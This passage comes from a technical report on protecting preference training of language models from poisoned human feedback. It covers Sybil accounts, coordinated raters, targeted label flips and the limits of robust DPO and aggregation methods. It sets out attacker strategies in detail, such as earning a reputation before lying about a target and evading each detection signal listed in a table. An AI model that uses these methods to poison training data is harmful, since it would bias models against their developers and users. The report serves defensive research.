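| After the majority vote | 71% | 79% | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| After the next round | 50% | 100% | 0 | Unlimited |

The coordinated raters agree with the majority more often because they supply three of the seven votes. This higher agreement gives them more total weight than the four honest raters, so they decide every answer in the next round. The method then estimates that the coordinated raters are perfectly accurate and the honest ones are no better than chance.

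These three raters lied about everything at random. They would do better to rate carefully until they earned a reputation, then lie only about the target. If the method estimated their accuracy at 90% and the honest raters' at 80%, the three would have a total weight of 6.6 against 5.5 for the four honest raters, enough to outvote them on comparisons involving the target.

Raters can make the same mistakes without coordinating, for example by asking the same chatbot for the answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this. The developer first gets a language model's answers to the questions. A rater then gains a point for agreeing with another rater on the same question, and loses a point if their answer to one question matches the other rater's answer to a different question that the model answered the same way.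 Two raters who copy the model agree in both cases, so their points cancel out. Raters who think for themselves agree more often when they answer the same question, so they gain points on average.

Tests on two sets of subjective labels supported the weaker assumptions behind this method but not the stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it can catch people who copy or guess on some of their questions, but that catching arbitrary cheating may require checking many answers against the truth. The correction also needs a sample of whatever the raters have in common. A developer can get one by querying a popular chatbot that raters use, but has no similar way to get an attacker's plan.

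### When honest raters look coordinated

All these methods look for people who agree with each other and disagree with everyone else, which also describes a minority. Suppose a few hundred users write in a regional dialect that the model often misunderstands, and 60% of their ratings are negative, compared with 20% for other users. They use the same expressions, so a program that groups prompts by wording may put them together. They disagree with a reward model trained mostly on other people's ratings. Many live in the same area and may share a mobile network.

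Three signals then point to the same accounts, but all three have the same innocent cause. A developer who treated them as independent evidence would wrongly be very confident of having found an attack. Removing these ratings would hide a real fault in the model, and the fault would get worse if the next version were trained only on ratings from people whose prompts the model already interpreted correctly.

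Paid raters' judgements can also change together. If everyone on a late shift is tired and starts to prefer shorter responses, their ratings will change at the same time and in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may systematically affect raters' judgements, and proposes an audit to test for it.

Before deleting anything, the developer could ask separately recruited people to judge a sample of the suspicious responses again. If the complaints about dialect are genuine, other speakers of the dialect should agree with them. Reviewers who don't speak it might not see the problem, so the developer has to choose reviewers carefully.

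In the table, "tested" means that someone has tried the signal on people's judgements of model outputs. "Plausible" means that the signal has worked on other data or has a clear rationale, but apparently no one has published a test of it on feedback used for training. "Unsuitable" applies only to coordinated raters, since some of these methods work well against careless ones.

| Signal | What it needs | How an attacker avoids it | Status |
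|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the same pair of models | Many votes on each pair | Follow the public ranking when the target is absent | Tested on simulated leaderboard attacks |
| Disagreement about one-off responses | A prediction in place of the average | Rate honestly on other subjects | Unsuitable alone |
| Similar profiles | Prompts grouped by meaning | Reword prompts and vary the topics | Plausible, with many false positives |
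| Many ratings on one topic | A normal count for each topic | Spread the ratings out or wait for a launch | Plausible |
| The same accounts in several distorted topics | Accounts that the attacker reuses | Use each account once | Plausible |
| Shared timing | The time of each rating | Take months instead of days | Plausible against hurried attackers |
| Shared devices or networks | Connection, device or payment records | Use separate connections or pay real people | Plausible against cheap attacks |
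| Content of the account's conversations | Full prompts and responses | Write natural prompts and add cover conversations | Plausible |
| Known-answer comparisons | Control over what raters see | Answer them correctly | Unsuitable unless they cover the target |
| Rater-reliability models | Several raters for each comparison | Agree with one another, or earn trust first | Unsuitable |

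## Which robust aggregation methods carry over to preference training?

The simplest way to limit the effect of undetected false ratings is to cap how many ratings count from each account.

Suppose 2,000 honest people each compare five pairs of responses, where one response in each pair recommends brand A and the other brand B. They prefer A in 55% of the 10,000 comparisons. An attacker with 20 accounts then adds 2,000 votes for B, which puts B ahead with 54.2%. If the developer counts only five votes per account, 100 of the false votes remain and B's share falls to 45.5%. This limit discards no honest votes, because no honest person voted more than five times. But if the attacker opens 400 accounts and casts five votes from each, B leads with 54.2% again.

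With the cap, the attacker's cost depends on the number of accounts rather than the number of votes. Winning the comparison for B takes 201 accounts instead of one account casting 1,001 votes. At the earlier prices, those 201 accounts cost about $20 with phone numbers or $1,000 with paid raters.

A narrow lead can matter a lot in preference training. A reward model fitted to the honest votes, 55% of which favor A, scores A higher by 0.20, because σ(0.20) is 55%. Adding the false votes makes it score B higher by 0.17, and tuning then makes the language model recommend B more often.

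### Correcting for careless mistakes

Most research on bad labels in preference training concerns mistakes rather than deliberate attacks. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in common preference data sets are wrong, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a usual range of 5% to 20%.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label is flipped at random with the same probability ε, which is less than one half. They start from the ordinary loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

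L(preferred, rejected) = −ln σ(m)

Here m is a constant times how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Their corrected loss subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(preferred, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, preferred)] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.2 and m is 1 for the correct order of a pair. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is right and 1.31 if it is flipped, so it averages 0.51. The corrected loss is −0.02 for the right label and 1.65 for the flipped one. It averages 0.31, which is what the ordinary loss would be if every label were right.

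With this correction, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data to reach the same accuracy as with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 2.8 times as much data when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 times as much when 40% are. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so no amount of data is enough.

In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as with clean labels. The theory assumes that the developer knows the flip rate ε, but Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it on held-out data in practice.

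This guarantee covers only random errors. Random flips pull every result towards 50%, so the correction pushes it back away from 50%. If randomly flipping 10% of votes reduces A's share from 55% to 54%, the correction restores it to 55%. But an attacker's votes all favour B, and once B leads, the correction increases its lead. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that their method reacts more strongly than ordinary DPO to a flipped label, and that it works because most labels are right.

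An older alternative, *label smoothing*, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other. It makes the model less confident in every label, which shrinks B's lead but can't reverse it. It also shrinks leads that come from honest labels.

False preference pairs can do much more harm when they concentrate on one target than when they are random. By Chowdhury and colleagues' formula, about 4% more data would make up for 1% random flips. But when Baumgärtner and colleagues added 1% false pairs, all about one name, to a set of 349,000 comparisons, the reward model scored the attacker's text above people's original choice 90% of the time, up from 65%. They found that using separate data for the reward model and the language model reduced the effect of such attacks.

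### When an attacker chooses the false labels

According to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), methods that don't assume a particular kind of noise usually prepare for the worst case, which tends to make them too cautious.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It assumes an attacker who can inspect the whole data set and then change any share ε of it, including the responses as well as the labels. The method adapts least trimmed squares to reward models, fitting the model only to the share 1 − ε of comparisons that agree with it best. In its general form, the method then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of a range of plausible reward models.

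The table applies three of these methods to the two brands, for a model that can learn only one overall preference between them. Each method assumes that one vote in six is false, which is correct during the attack.

| Method | B's share, honest votes only | B's share with 2,000 false votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| Label smoothing | 46.7% | 52.8% |
| Noise-corrected loss | 42.5% | 56.3% |
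| Trimming the worst-fitting sixth | 34.0% | 65.0% |

None of these methods restores A's lead, even though the developer knows exactly how many votes are false. Trimming does worst because votes for A are now the minority and fit less well, so it removes 2,000 honest votes.

This doesn't contradict Mandal and colleagues' theorem, which limits how far the model's average reward can fall below the best possible. The theorem covers false labels concentrated on one topic, but it limits only their effect on that average. If 1% of prompts concern these brands, a model that always recommends the wrong one can still have an average reward close to the best possible. The theorem also assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the data cover the possible responses well enough.

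Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) say that the method in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* is the first version of DPO designed to resist labels that an attacker has flipped strategically. They mainly study a simplified model with fixed features, in which flipping a label changes the direction of training by an amount that depends only on how different the two responses are. A developer can therefore calculate which labels would do the most damage if they were false. If at most K labels are false, the method removes the K most influential pairs without trying to identify the flipped labels. Flipping labels doesn't change which pairs are removed, because a pair's influence is the same whichever response wins.

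Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs have an influence of 1 and the rest have 0.2. Without a defence, an attacker who flips 100 labels can shift the average training step by 0.01. If the developer removes the 100 most influential pairs, the attacker can shift it by only 0.002. But removing those pairs also discards honest information, which could shift the step by up to 0.012.

Yang and colleagues' worst-case bound is the sum of these two effects, 0.014. This exceeds the 0.01 an attacker could achieve with no defence, and it would do so whatever the influence scores were. The defence therefore helps only if the removed pairs mostly agree with the rest, so that losing them does little harm. Yang and colleagues say their theorem doesn't rank methods, and they report that removal helped most when the false labels were concentrated on influential pairs.

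The guarantee holds no matter which labels are flipped, up to K of them, even if they all concern one topic. But the developer has to choose K, and an attacker with enough accounts can flip more than K labels.

### Raters who exaggerate

A real person with a single account can also distort the result by exaggerating their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each want the model to suit their own taste. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do.

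Suppose Alice cares only about brevity and Bob only about detail. A medium-length response scores 0.5 for each quality, while a terse one scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for detail. If both rate honestly, the medium response has a total reward of 1 and the terse one has 0.75, so the model learns to give medium responses. If Alice instead rates as though she disliked detail as much as Bob likes it, their ratings of detail cancel out and only brevity counts, so the terse response wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Alice's real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Bob's falls from 0.5 to 0.

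Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can make an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method, meaning one where raters can never gain by lying, can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof uses a classic result about voting, that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either can give a low average reward, because everyone else may hate that voter's favourite and both fixed options may be useless. This is a worst case, and methods can do better if raters' tastes are less opposed or the developer accepts a small incentive to lie.

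Their own method leaves such an incentive in place. It estimates each person's weights for qualities such as brevity and detail from that person's comparisons alone, then takes the median weight for each quality. If Alice, Bob and Carol give detail weights of 0, 1 and 0.8, the median is 0.8. If Alice pretends hers is −1, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.27 but the median stays at 0.8. The method also allows for estimation error by planning for the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

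The guarantee assumes that a developer can adjust each quality independently, so it doesn't cover a trade-off like the one between brevity and detail. It also requires a lot of data from each person. The possible loss of average reward is of the order

√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons per rater. With 100 raters and ten qualities, each rater would have to make about ten million comparisons to bring the second term down to 0.1, leaving constants aside. The method may work better than this bound suggests, but the PRISM volunteers came nowhere near that number.

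A simpler option is to take the median of several people's scores for the same response. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) uses medians and trimmed means to combine scores when some evaluators may be malicious. This approach could work for paid raters, but not for chat responses that only one person has rated.

Neither kind of median solves the Sybil problem. If 1,100 of the 2,000 honest people prefer brand A and 900 prefer B, the median rater prefers A. If an attacker then adds 400 accounts that favor B, 1,300 of the 2,400 raters prefer B, and the median rater does too. Strategyproofness means that one rater can't gain by lying, but it doesn't protect against someone who controls 400 raters.

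### Letting raters earn influence

In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue that if most raters are dishonest about one subject, no way of combining their ratings can recover the truth about it, even if they are honest about most other subjects. Their proof appears to have a gap, because the dishonest raters behave identically in the two cases it compares but the honest raters don't. The basic point is still sound, because if 70% of raters choose B and 30% choose A, the ratings alone can't show which group is lying.

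The developer therefore needs outside evidence. In a recommender, the influence limiter gets it from the user, whose later rating shows whether earlier raters were helpful. In preference training, the developer can get similar evidence for tasks with checkable answers by running the code or looking up the claim that a rater approved, and can then increase or reduce that rater's allowance.

The check has to measure what the attacker is trying to change. For example, a test of whether a program runs might not catch the missing security check in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. If the developer can check every response, they can train on the results directly and have less need for raters. An influence limiter would be most useful when the developer can check only a sample.

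But sampling weakens the limiter's guarantee. As with known-answer comparisons, an account could be honest wherever the developer checks and lie only about the target. The developer could give each rater a separate allowance for each topic, but honest raters would then have to earn influence in every topic. In the earlier example this took seven helpful ratings, more than many people would give on one subject.

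Random checks can also miss a small topic. If 1% of responses concern the topic and the developer checks 1% of all responses, only about one response in 10,000 is both on the topic and checked. Ghasemi and Crowley's method uses such checks to learn where to trust each rater. In their simulations, it recovered the truth when 80% of raters were dishonest, while a median-based method did worse than simple averaging.

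The closest published relative of the influence limiter comes from Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*. Raters state how likely one response is to be better than another, and the system later learns which one customers preferred. It then updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The constant α is about 0.2 for 100 raters over 100 rounds. A rater who is completely wrong every time keeps about 10% of the original weight after ten rounds, while one with an average squared error of 0.1 keeps about 82%. Hao and Duan prove that raters who want to maximize their influence should report what they really believe. They tested the method only in simulation, with randomly generated preferences.

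Hao and Duan's method is a poor defence against Sybils, however, because every rater starts with full weight. Resnick and Sami's limiter starts new raters with almost none, so 400 new accounts can't do much damage at once. Hao and Duan's method also barely penalizes lies about a single topic. One completely false answer among 50 comparisons reduces a rater's weight by at most an extra 0.4% in that round. And if the attacker's accounts are also among the customers, they can influence the outcome used to judge which raters were right.

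Later facts usually can't prove a rating wrong on matters of taste, such as whether a poem is moving or a reply is too formal. A personalized model is a partial exception, because a user's later choices show whether other people's ratings helped predict what she likes. A developer could use those choices to limit other people's influence on the responses she sees, much as Resnick and Sami proposed for recommenders, but apparently nobody has published a test of this.

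The developer would also need to know how much each rating changed the model, but measuring this by retraining without each rating in turn would take far too much computation. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates these effects for a reward model, using a small set of comparisons labelled by a trusted expert. Alice's own later choices could replace the expert's labels if she makes enough of them.
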